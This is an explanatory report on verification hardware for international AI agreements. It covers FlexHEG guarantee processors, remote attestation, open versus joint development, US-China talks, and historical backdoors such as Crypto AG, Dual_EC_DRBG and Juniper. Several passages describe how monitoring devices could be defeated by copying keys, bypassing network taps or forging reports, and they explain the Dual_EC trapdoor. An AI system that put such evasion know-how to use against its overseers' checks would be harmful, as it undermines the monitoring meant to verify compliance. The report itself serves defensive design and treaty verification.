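# Open, classified or jointly international development of AI verification hardware

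## What AI verification hardware is and what the three development paths are

AI verification hardware is any device, in or around AI chips and their data centres, that produces evidence of whether a state is keeping an agreement on AI. States may want this evidence before they agree to any limit, because a state that holds back while its rival secretly continues ends up worse off. Most of this hardware does not exist yet. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the US research organisation RAND, surveyed the options and concluded that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of them.

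Whoever funds such a device has to decide early who may see the design and who gets a say in it. A government can publish everything, keep the work secret, or develop the device jointly with the rival that will have to trust its readings.

### One monitored data centre

Suppose two states agree that neither will train an AI model using more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Training is the computation that produces a model, and inference is the use of a finished model, for instance to answer questions. One state has a data centre with 10,000 AI chips and a monitoring device beside them. The state that owns the data centre is the Prover, since it must show that it complies, and the state that checks its evidence is the Verifier. Because the limit binds both states, each is the Prover for its own data centres and the Verifier for the other's.

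Inspectors could do part of the verification without a new device. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that physical access can often substitute for technology that is not ready. For example, inspectors can count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. But cameras cannot show what the chips are computing, and the Prover is very unlikely to let foreign inspectors read its models, training data and code to find out. The device therefore has to support a narrow claim about the computation while keeping the rest confidential.

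The most obvious claim to verify is how much computation was done. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which the data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, the Verifier checks it, and the Prover then argues that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each capable of at most 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. Over 90 days, they provide 21.6 million chip-hours and could perform about 7.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, nearly eight times the limit. A forbidden training run would need only about 2.8 million chip-hours, so the Prover has to account convincingly for the other 18.8 million, or 87% of the total. Scher and Thiergart also expect that a cheating state might spread its training run over many sites, so the Verifier can tolerate fewer unexplained chip-hours at each one.

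The Verifier could check the register by re-running a sample of the declared work and seeing whether the results match. This would require a computing cluster that both states trust not to leak what they run on it, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

The Prover may also claim that a particular model ran. The standard tool for checking this is a cryptographic hash, a function that turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same string. The Prover can therefore share a model's hash without sharing the model. If the two states later test a model for dangerous abilities, the device can compare hashes to confirm that the tested model and the one in daily use are the same file, but it cannot confirm that the test was any good.

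The Verifier may also want to know whether the chips are training a model or only running one. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large volumes of data, while chips that produce text send out very little. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest giving each group of, say, 128 chips fast links to one another and a very slow link to the outside, enough for text but too slow for efficient training across groups. They are less hopeful that power consumption alone can distinguish training from running a model when a well-resourced state is trying to disguise the activity.

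These are all technical claims. Baker and colleagues say that a separate analysis is needed to determine whether a cap of 10<sup>25</sup> operations makes anyone safer.

### The parts of the device

The most frequently discussed design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a study commissioned by the British research funder ARIA, describes its two main parts. A *guarantee processor* sits between the AI chip and the outside world, where it can read all the data and instructions that pass in and out. It can encrypt and sign what it sends, and many such processors can pool their records, so that the Verifier receives a statement such as "this model took less than X operations to train" without learning the exact figure. A *secure enclosure* surrounds both the AI chip and the guarantee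 processor. If someone drills into it, sensors trigger a circuit that wipes the device's secrets and, if the designers choose, also blows microscopic fuses that permanently disable the AI chip.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some variant of this is feasible, though they expect early versions to be less secure and to support only simpler rules.

Other devices stand further from the chip. A *network tap* copies the data that passes between chips, so that a separate trusted computer can compare it with the work the Prover declared. Analog sensors record physical quantities such as power use. Baker and colleagues see the attraction of both in that the owner of an existing data centre could add them to chips already in place, although the strongest taps would need redesigned hardware next to the chip. Security features inside the AI chip itself offer the closest view of its work, but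 then everyone depends on the chip's supplier, and the owner may have to replace older chips. (The same paper files FlexHEGs under network taps. The boundaries are loose.)

The Verifier is probably thousands of kilometres away, so it needs evidence that a message comes from the genuine device and that the device is running the right program. The usual solution is *remote attestation*, in which a device signs a statement about its hardware and the software it is running. When the monitoring device starts, a small piece of code fixed in its circuits computes the hash of the firmware, the low-level program about to run. The Verifier sends a random number that it has never used before. The device joins this number to the hash and signs both with its private key, a secret number stored inside it. The Verifier holds the matching public key, which can be used to check the signature but not to produce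 one. The random number shows that the reply is not a recording of an earlier one, and the hash shows whether the firmware is the version that both states approved.

The start-up code and the private key form the device's *root of trust*, which must work correctly for any other security claim to hold. In Scher and Thiergart's example, chips report their own location, and anyone who extracts a chip's key can make the chip appear to be somewhere else. In the monitored data centre, a Prover with a copy of the key could use an ordinary laptop to sign reports of work that never happened. Even if the key is safe, attestation identifies the firmware but doesn't show that it is free of flaws or that the circuits match their design.

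### Two opposite fears

The Prover is letting equipment into its most sensitive building, and its first worry is spying. A processor that can read everything going into and out of an AI chip would be one of the most useful devices a foreign intelligence service could control. A *backdoor*, a hidden feature or flaw that gives its maker secret access or control, could leak small amounts of stolen data inside messages that look innocent. It could also corrupt a training run in ways that engineers would mistake for random faults.

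Verification hardware could also make remote shutdown possible. Petrie and colleagues kept the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. But they also suggest that devices could be required to install a firmware update at regular intervals, for example every three months, with the processor blocking the AI chip if they don't. Whoever signs the updates could then stop the data centre by refusing to sign. Petrie and colleagues leave open who would control the rules on a device, with options ranging from the chip's owner alone to a quorum of states. Baker and colleagues advise caution with any verification device that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest that several parties should have to approve each enforcement action.

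The danger for the Verifier is forged evidence. The device will spend years in a building that the Prover controls, where the Prover's best laboratories can work on it. The Prover's engineers might open the enclosure without setting off the sensors and copy the key. They might run a cable around the network tap, feed a power meter a false signal, or declare harmless work that resembles what the chips did. They might also leave the device alone and train the forbidden model in a second, undeclared data centre. Monitors in the first building cannot detect that, which is one reason Baker and colleagues pair the hardware with whistleblowers, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work.

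Who made the device largely determines which fear is worse. The Prover will suspect a backdoor in a device the Verifier built, while the Verifier will suspect that a device the Prover built is a fake. Both may distrust a device bought from a third country. A concession to one side can also easily harm the other. For example, the Prover may reasonably ask to take sample devices apart to look for a spying circuit, but its engineers would also learn how to defeat the enclosure.

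### Open, classified and joint development

In *open development*, the developers publish the design files, the code, the threat model (the attacks the device must withstand) and the test results. Petrie and colleagues want FlexHEGs to be fully open source so that every party can audit them. In *classified development*, a government develops the device under secrecy rules and decides what others may see. In *joint development*, rival states or their researchers make the design decisions together.

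The three development paths can be combined, because "open" and "classified" describe who can see the design, while "joint" describes who makes the decisions. If an American laboratory published its whole design, Chinese engineers could read all of it but would have no say in decisions about it. A joint project could give both governments a say and keep the design secret from everyone else. A government could also begin in secret and publish later, though a suspicious rival would wonder what happened in the years before publication.

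A programme can also choose different paths for different parts of a device. Different people make the parts of the monitoring device in the example at different times, and the case for secrecy is much stronger for some parts than for others.

| Layer | In the monitored data centre | What bears on the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The claims the device must support, the attacks it must survive, the data it must never release | The two states can negotiate these without exchanging a single circuit |
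| Chip logic | The circuits of the guarantee processor | A rival will want to search them for backdoors; commercial suppliers may own some of them |
| Firmware | The program on the processor, and every later update | Easy to publish and to identify by its hash, but each update reopens the question |
| Enclosure | Casing, sensors and tamper response | Details help an attacker, yet the Verifier needs some ground for believing that the casing works |
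| Keys | The private keys that sign reports and updates | They stay secret on every path; the dispute is over who creates them and who may use them |
| Manufacture | Factory, packaging and delivery | A published design says little about the chip that actually arrives |
| Findings about weaknesses | Results of attacks by friendly testers | Publication before a repair tells a cheating Prover how to cheat |

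Even a "fully open" design has to keep its signing keys secret, because a signature that anyone can produce is useless. Manufacturing is a problem on all three paths, since two states could agree on all of the firmware and still disagree about the factory that makes the hardware. Petrie and colleagues say that all relevant parties would have to be satisfied with how the supply chain for the processors and enclosures is secured and monitored. Baker and colleagues list checking a scanned chip against its design files as an unsolved problem.

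### Where the United States and China stand

The United States and China have a fairly new channel of communication, but nothing they have announced so far limits AI development or provides for monitoring devices.

On 20 September 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. According to The Jakarta Post's *Bessent proposes US-China AI safety notifications in talks with Chinese vice premier* (2026), US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that export controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment were not on the agenda for the AI talks. This omission matters for verification hardware because the devices would sit beside or inside those chips, so engineers from the two countries who tried to design one together could soon run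 into the controls.

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping took up the idea at their Washington summit later that week. According to the White House account quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), they agreed to a channel for incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, with the next exchange due by November. The White House did not define an incident. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, added that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump said of the American lead, "I'm not looking to open it up" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). He was talking about AI in general, not safety devices, but the remark is discouraging for joint development.

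By mid-November the incident channel was still not working, VOA (2026) reported from Reuters. The United States and nine partners had meanwhile signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, which commits them to act together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology. Bessent was more hopeful about the dialogue, and said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). On 16 November, three days before the presidents met again in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

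After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that this rule appears in no written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. A data-centre device that counts chip-hours would not help much, because it cannot show who authorised a strike. Petrie and colleagues consider fitting guarantee processors to military systems such as drones, but they call the idea more speculative and see no easy way to ensure that an army could not swap out the processor once a conflict began.

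According to the Chinese account in Global Times, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Chips did not come up in that account or in Trump's opening remarks, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* noted. CNA also quoted an analyst who thought Trump had less room to deliver on his promises after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November.

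The two presidents are due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Days before that meeting, The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported that military contacts were expanding but that progress was slow on a memorandum about preventing accidents between the two armed forces, partly because officials in Washington disagreed about it. Monitoring devices in each other's data centres would require much more from both governments than that memorandum does.

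## Past sabotage of security equipment and the checks a rival will demand

Intelligence services have tampered with security equipment before, and engineers in Beijing and Washington know the cases well. If one government offered the other a monitoring device, the other's engineers would ask what rules out a repeat. The tampering happened at different stages. Crypto AG's machines were designed with a weakness, an intruder added one to Juniper's firewalls through an update, and American spies tampered with routers while they were being shipped to customers. A check that would have caught one of these could easily miss the others.

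### Crypto AG

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to governments. The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, signed a secret agreement in 1970 to run it together, according to DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020). Each agency held half the shares from 12 June 1970, and the CIA held all of them from 30 June 1994, according to Crypto Museum, a Dutch museum whose staff advised the journalists who later exposed the operation.

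The company's founder, Boris Hagelin, had been helping the Americans for years by then. He had a "handshake deal" with the American codebreaker William Friedman, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, which cites a leaked CIA history. Crypto Museum calls the early arrangement a "denial operation", meaning that Hagelin kept his best machines from certain countries. After 1970, the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and decodes foreign communications, controlled nearly everything the company did, according to a Washington Post extract republished by Bunk.

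The NSA supplied ciphers that looked sound but that its own codebreakers could defeat, and the factory built them into the machines. A customer who tested the machines would have noticed nothing wrong, since two rigged machines with the same key could decrypt each other's messages and the encrypted text still looked like gibberish. The company also sold secure versions to friendly governments, so a buyer who studied one machine thoroughly might still have learned little about the next.

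In the 1980s, messages encrypted on the machines made up roughly 40% of the foreign communications that American codebreakers processed, according to the CIA history cited by Daily Sabah (2020). Neither the Soviet Union nor China was a customer, though several countries friendly to them were.

The operation came to light slowly. Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, in 1992 and held him for nine months on suspicion of spying. In 1995 *The Baltimore Sun* reported that the NSA had rigged the machines. The company denied it and went on selling until the CIA disposed of the business in 2018. The documents became public only in February 2020, through the German broadcaster ZDF, the Washington Post and Swiss television. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2020) remarked in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* that this wasn't really news, since people in his field had long known of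 the backdoors. The documents did add new detail. By then customers had had about 25 years of public warning, and many had kept the machines anyway.

### Dual_EC_DRBG and the Juniper firewalls

Encryption keys are random numbers, so anyone who can predict a device's random numbers can work out its keys. A monitoring device in a data centre would need a random-number generator to create the private key that signs its reports. A predictable generator could let an outsider forge the reports.

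The NSA designed the random-number generator Dual_EC_DRBG, and the US standards agency, NIST, published it in a 2006 standard. It uses an elliptic curve, which is a set of points with a rule for adding two of them to get a third. Adding a point P to itself s times gives the point sP. A computer can calculate sP quickly even when s has 77 digits, but nobody knows a practical way to find s from P and sP.

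The standard fixes two points on the curve, P and Q. The generator holds a secret number s, called its state, and goes through two steps each time someone asks it for random bits:

1. It computes sP and takes that point's horizontal coordinate as its new state, t.
2. It computes tQ, takes the horizontal coordinate, drops the first 16 of its 256 bits and hands over the rest.

In the next round it will compute tP to get its next state, and an attacker who learns that state can predict everything that follows. This ought to be impossible, because the output reveals something about tQ but not about tP. But suppose the attacker knows a secret number d that links the two points, so that P = dQ. The attacker first tries all 65,536 possibilities for the 16 missing bits, which recovers tQ among some false candidates. Multiplying by d then gives

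d(tQ) = t(dQ) = tP,

and the horizontal coordinate of tP is the generator's next state. A little more output shows which candidate was right.

Suppose the points were ordinary numbers, with Q = 3, P = 15, the secret number d = 5 and the state t = 7. The attacker sees tQ = 21 and multiplies it by d to get 105, which is also 7 × 15, or tP. With ordinary numbers, anyone could find d by dividing P by Q. Nobody can do that division on the curve, but whoever chooses the points can pick d first and use it to calculate one point from the other.

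NIST's standard didn't explain how the NSA had chosen Q. Two employees of Certicom, a Canadian cryptography company, had described the trapdoor in a 2005 patent application, and in August 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, presented it at a cryptography conference. They said they did not know whether anyone had d. NIST left the generator in the standard. RSA Security, an American company, had made it the default random number generator in a widely used software library, and Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid the company $10 million under a contract that included this choice. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened its product.

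In September 2013 *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had put a backdoor in the standard, citing documents leaked by the former agency contractor Edward Snowden. NIST advised against using the generator that month and published a version of the standard without it in 2015. Nobody has publicly produced d for the NSA's points. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) says only that people have "speculated" about deliberate weakening. That seems a little too cautious given the 2013 reporting, although the mathematics proves only that the designer could have kept a key.

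From 2008, Juniper Networks, an American manufacturer of network equipment, also used the Dual_EC generator in its NetScreen firewalls, which filter an organisation's traffic and encrypt what it sends between sites. Juniper chose its own Q and said it passed the output through a second generator, which should have protected the firewalls even if someone knew d. In 2012 an intruder got into Juniper's code and replaced its Q with another.

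Juniper found the unauthorised code during an internal review and announced it in December 2015, about three years after the change. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (2016), Stephen Checkoway and colleagues compared versions of the firmware and found that a programming error had kept the second generator from ever running. The firewalls also sent raw random numbers unencrypted at the start of an encrypted connection, just before generating the secret key, so someone who knew the new d could have read the traffic just by listening.

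Juniper has never publicly named the intruder. Bloomberg reported in 2021, citing people involved in the company's investigation, that the intruder was a hacking group linked to the Chinese government. If so, Chinese hackers used an American-designed weakness against an American company's customers, which gives both governments a reason to bring up the case.

### Equipment intercepted in transit

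The NSA has also tampered with equipment after it left the factory. In his book *No Place to Hide* (2014), the journalist Glenn Greenwald published an internal NSA report from June 2010 that explains the procedure. NSA staff diverted servers and routers on their way to a target, took them to a secret site, installed implants that would contact the agency, repacked the boxes and sent them on. A photograph in the files shows staff opening a carton from Cisco, an American router maker. Cisco said it did not work with any government to weaken its products, and an executive said in 2015 that the company had begun shipping some sensitive customers' equipment to decoy addresses.

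Nobody outside the agency knows how long this went on. Its staff described it as established practice in 2010, and the public learned of it about four years later. In one of their examples, an implant in equipment bound for Syria's state telecommunications company first made contact several months after the interception. A customer who watched the equipment's network traffic for its first week might well have seen no sign of the implant.

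### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

Unlike in these cases, nobody has publicly shown that the backdoor in China's complaint about the H20 exists. The H20 is an AI chip that the American company Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reported that China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 and told it to explain the chip's security risks and submit proof.

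According to Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025), the regulator asserted that the H20 has a backdoor because tracking and remote-shutdown technologies are built into it. The regulator's own wording, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, is weaker. It spoke of "serious security issues" with Nvidia's chips, on the grounds that US lawmakers had called for tracking features and that unnamed American AI experts had said Nvidia's tracking and shutdown technologies were mature. Those grounds are a reason to ask whether the H20 contains these technologies, but they aren't evidence that it does.

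Nvidia denied the next day that its chips had backdoors (Qian, 2025, *Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns*). Within days its chief security officer published a longer statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which again denied that the chips had such features and also rejected them on principle. Denials do little to reassure a suspicious customer, because Crypto AG issued them too. By 12 August Chinese authorities had sent notices discouraging companies from using the H20, most strongly for government and national-security work, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

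As of early December 2026, the regulator does not appear to have published a finding or any technical evidence, and the trade has shifted to other chips. President Trump allowed sales of the more powerful H200 in December 2025, but Beijing was slow to approve purchases and Nvidia sold few of them, according to The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026). Nvidia has since said that it stopped selling them, Maggie Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Beijing's reluctance is weak evidence about whether the chips contain backdoors, because China also has a commercial interest in steering buyers towards its own chips.

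### The Chip Security Act

The lawmakers' proposal that worried the Chinese regulator, the Chip Security Act, is now close to becoming law. A bipartisan group introduced it in the House of Representatives on 15 May 2025 in response to reports of chip smuggling into China, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The original text, quoted in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*, gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days from enactment to require "location verification" on advanced chips before export.

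A chip can prove roughly where it is by answering quickly. A server at a known location sends it a random number to sign, as in remote attestation, and measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives five milliseconds after the number was sent must come from within about 500 kilometres. A smuggler can delay the reply but not speed it up, so a chip in Shenzhen cannot pass for one in Texas unless someone has copied its private key.

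*The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the CAIS Action Fund, an American advocacy group, claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. But the clause it quotes only prevents the bill from being read as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A Chinese lawyer would quickly notice that this still leaves a manufacturer free to add a kill switch.

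The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026. FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Chip Security Act* (2025), records a vote of 42 to 0, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent the sponsors needed, agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill, according to people who spoke to Eastland. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century. The Commerce Department would then have to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad, and chipmakers would have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to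 AI chips*.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded to a Senate committee on 3 December that computers with Nvidia chips had reached China illegally, though he denied that the company had knowingly diverted any, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

Nvidia has started tracking some chips before the law requires it. Its Fleet Intelligence software uses operating data and network delays to estimate where chips are located, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that companies outside the United States that rent out AI chips, known as "neoclouds", would have to install it. The software already covers more than 100,000 chips, and Nvidia will use it to confirm their identity and location when US export officials inspect, according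 to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

A Chinese official could fairly point out that Nvidia went from denying hidden tracking to demanding open tracking in sixteen months. The two positions are consistent, since the customer installs Fleet Intelligence and knows it is there, and the change is not evidence of what was inside an H20 in 2025. But the location check is one of the technologies now in commercial use that most resemble treaty verification hardware, and its purpose is to keep chips away from China. Anyone who later proposes similar technology as a neutral instrument will have to address that history.

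### From each case to a check

The table below lists the check each case suggests and whether publishing the design, developing it jointly or letting the rival inspect finished devices would have revealed the problem.

| Case and standing of the evidence | Check a rival will demand | Published design | Joint design | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG: demonstrated, from the CIA's own history | Disclosure of who owns, funds and advises the designer; independent analysis of every cipher | Probably, if the machines sold matched the published cipher | Probably; the NSA would have had to defend its ciphers to the customers' own experts | Only if inspectors extracted the cipher and analysed it |
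| Dual_EC: trapdoor proved possible, intent reported, possession of d never shown | A public derivation for every fixed number in the design | Yes, and it did, but NIST kept the standard for years | Yes, if both sides had generated Q together | No; inspectors could read Q but could not calculate d |
| Juniper: altered code demonstrated, culprit reported but not officially named | A rebuild of the firmware from source after every update, compared with what the device runs | Yes, if someone had compared each release with the last | Not alone; the change came four years after the design | Yes, with a trusted earlier copy for comparison |
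| Interception: demonstrated, from the NSA's internal report | Seals, custody records and a comparison of delivered devices with a reference | No | No | Sometimes, depending on how well the implant was hidden |
| H20: alleged, without published evidence | A full list of remote functions, with tests of what the chip sends and accepts | Could settle much of the dispute, but not what the factory made | Would reduce suspicion of the design | Could find a backdoor but not prove that there is none |
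| Chip Security Act: openly proposed | Written limits on what the location check reports, to whom, and who can change it | Would show what the check does at release | Would let the rival refuse unwanted functions | Would show present behaviour, not later updates |

No single safeguard covers every row. Publication works best against a bad design, but only if someone competent reads the material and someone with authority acts on it. Openness alone doesn't protect a project, as the 2024 backdoor in *xz* showed, when a trusted contributor hid malicious code in a widely used open-source program. Of the three safeguards, only inspection could have caught the intercepted routers, and it would also have to detect hardware Trojans, which are malicious changes to a chip's circuits.

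The Dual_EC problem has an unusually simple remedy. Each government picks a random number and publishes its hash, which commits it to the number without revealing it. Both then reveal their numbers, and a public formula combines them to produce the generator's point Q. Neither side can steer the result, and neither learns d, the secret number that would serve as a trapdoor. If NIST had shown that Q was chosen in a similar way, the generator would still have been slow, but there would have been no dispute over a trapdoor. Distrust of unexplained choices lasted long after the standard was withdrawn, and it helped persuade the international standards body to reject Simon and Speck, two later NSA ciphers.

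However, most design decisions cannot be derived from a formula. Aarne and Petrie recommend that engineers from states that distrust each other justify every choice in detail, so that any choice without a good technical reason stands out. They expect this to matter most for the secure enclosure, because physical defences are harder to prove correct than chip logic or firmware.

Aarne and Petrie also suggest a design for states that cannot manage that much cooperation. Each bloc makes its own security processor to a common specification, every message passes through both, and the device locks if the two disagree. A backdoor in one processor is then of little use without a matching one in the other. The part that compares the outputs would still need an enclosure that both blocs trust, perhaps one enclosure inside another. They think it would be bearable for security costs to rise from, say,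 5% to 10% of the price of the AI chip. However, the lock also gives each bloc a way to stop the other's chips, which is close to the remote shutdown that the Chinese regulator complained about.

### How much the cases prove

These cases show that states with the means to subvert security equipment have done so, sometimes for decades and sometimes with a supplier's help. They don't show how often it happens. We know of them because somebody leaked documents or found the code, so the list leaves out operations that nobody has exposed. It also leaves out the far larger amount of equipment that nobody tampered with. A Chinese engineer therefore can't use these cases to calculate the probability that a particular American device has a backdoor.

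The engineer can still estimate how much a test reduces the risk of a backdoor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 out of 1,000 possible device designs contain a backdoor, and that a test finds 80% of backdoors and never raises a false alarm. It rejects 80 designs. Of the 920 that pass, 20 contain a backdoor, so the risk has fallen from 10% to about 2%. If the engineer had started with a suspicion of 50%, the same test would bring the risk down to about 17%, which may still be too high. A test that cannot find the backdoor, such as checking that a Crypto AG machine encrypts and decrypts properly, does not change the risk. The history is most useful for identifying tests that cannot find a backdoor.

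A flaw in a shared design is in every device, so if a data centre has 10,000 monitoring devices, opening 200 of them instead of two does nothing more to reveal a trapdoor like Dual_EC's. Opening more devices does help a great deal against interception, where spies may have altered only a few.

Suspicion of an unexplained choice can be mistaken. When IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in the 1970s, the NSA influenced its internal tables, and many cryptographers suspected a backdoor. Around 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a powerful method of attack, and the tables turned out to be unusually resistant to it. IBM's designers later confirmed that they had known of the method all along and had kept quiet at the NSA's request. The suspicion had some basis, since the agency had also pressed for a short key that eventually made DES easy to break. But the key length was public,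 and the unexplained tables had made the cipher stronger.

A rival state would also be much harder to fool than most of Crypto AG's customers were. It would have its own cryptographers and chip laboratories, it would know that the supplier had a motive to insert a backdoor, and it could make examining the hardware a condition of the agreement. But a backdoor in verification hardware would be more valuable than access to diplomatic telegrams, so the supplier's intelligence service might put more effort into it.

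All of this gives a state good reason to refuse a device backed only by its maker's word, but it is a poor reason to refuse every foreign device whatever the evidence. No test can prove that a complicated machine has no hidden function, so a state that insists on such proof has in effect decided against verification hardware. The two sides can agree beforehand on the checks and on the results that would count as a pass. Each side should expect the devices it supplies to face the same checks it demands of foreign ones.

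## Publishing the designs so that rivals can audit them

Open development gives a rival's engineers the most to examine. They can work in their own laboratories with their own tools, without having to tell the other government what they examined. But developers can call a project open and still withhold something an auditor needs.

### What developers have to publish

The table lists what the developers of a monitoring device would have to publish and how far each item would take an auditor.

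| Published item | What an auditor can conclude | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Whether the designers planned for a state that has the device in its own building for years | Whether the defences work |
| Requirements | Whether the designers want the device to report anything beyond what the two states agreed | Whether the circuits and code meet the requirements |
| Chip source code | What the circuits should do, from reading, simulation and proof | Whether the factory made these circuits |
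| Firmware source and build instructions | Which program has the hash that the device reports | Flaws in the source that nobody has noticed |
| Enclosure drawings and materials | Which routes of attack the sensors cover | Attacks that nobody has thought of |
| Test data, including failures | How hard the testers tried, and whether others get the same results | Anything outside the tests |
| Reasons for each design choice | Whether every choice has a technical justification | Motives, where two options look equally good |

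Chip source code is text that describes circuits, and software converts this text into a layout for the factory. Auditors can simulate the circuits and test them with millions of messages without owning a chip, but simulation can't show whether the delivered chip matches the design.

Firmware is easier to tie to a real device. An engineer in Beijing can compile the published source, hash the result and compare it with the hash that the device signs during remote attestation. Normally the two hashes would differ even if nobody had cheated, because compilers often insert details such as the date or a folder name. The developers therefore have to provide a *reproducible build*, a procedure that gives everyone the same file down to the last bit. Everyone also has to use the same compiler, and the auditors need to examine it because a rigged compiler could put the same backdoor into every copy.

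OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, shows why auditors need to know the reasons for design choices. Its developers often represent "true" and "false" by the numbers 0x739 and 0x1d4 instead of 1 and 0. The two numbers differ in eight binary digits, so an attacker who flips one digit with a laser cannot turn "false" into "true". Without that explanation, a suspicious reader might see them as similar to the unexplained constants in an NSA cipher.

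A single missing document can hamper an audit. The British security company NCC Group (2023) audited the code of Caliptra, another open-source security design, with access to the full source. However, one specification the code followed was a draft available only to members of an industry body, so the auditors had to work from an outdated version.

### Why FlexHEG's designers want full openness

Within one country, a regulator could ask a cloud company to report how customers use its chips, but rival states may have no intermediary that they all trust. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) want the device to fill this role, so they think outsiders must be able to check everything it does. In their design, the device would send nothing out without the owner's permission and review, and the owner could compile each firmware update from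 the published source.

Publishing the verification hardware's design wouldn't require Nvidia to publish the design of its AI chips. Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that a separate guarantee processor can be smaller and simpler than an AI chip, and that its makers could publish its design without giving away trade secrets. If all data entering and leaving the AI chip has to pass through this processor, auditors also have less need to understand the chip itself.

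Reviewing an existing design would be quicker than creating a new one, but Aarne and Petrie doubt that commercial security processors are good enough. Manufacturers often tie them closely to their own proprietary systems, plan for weaker attackers than a hostile state, and cut testing short to get products out. Most buyers cannot judge the result. Aarne and Petrie think non-profit open-source projects could avoid most of these problems, and suggest OpenTitan, Caliptra and the seL4 operating-system kernel as possible starting points. A sufficiently suspicious state might still insist on a new design.

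Publishing the designs addresses the Prover's fear of a backdoor better than the Verifier's fear of forged evidence, because the Prover's engineers can also search the designs for weaknesses to exploit.

### OpenTitan and Caliptra

OpenTitan is a small chip that checks the signature on a computer's firmware before letting it run. Google developed it with partners, and lowRISC, a non-profit company in Cambridge, England, maintains it. It could supply the root of trust for a monitoring device, but it is far too slow to check AI workloads. Petrie and Aarne want a guarantee processor that can recheck the work of one of the 192 computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip.

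In March 2026 Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced that OpenTitan chips made by Nuvoton were in Chromebook laptops and would reach Google's data centres later in the year. The project runs more than 40,000 tests every night that together exercise over 90% of the design, though this doesn't mean that they have caught 90% of its flaws. According to lowRISC's *OpenTitan Earl Grey 2 to support CHERI and PQC* (2026), the partners are developing a successor in public until mid-2027, and it will have circuits that block many common memory errors.

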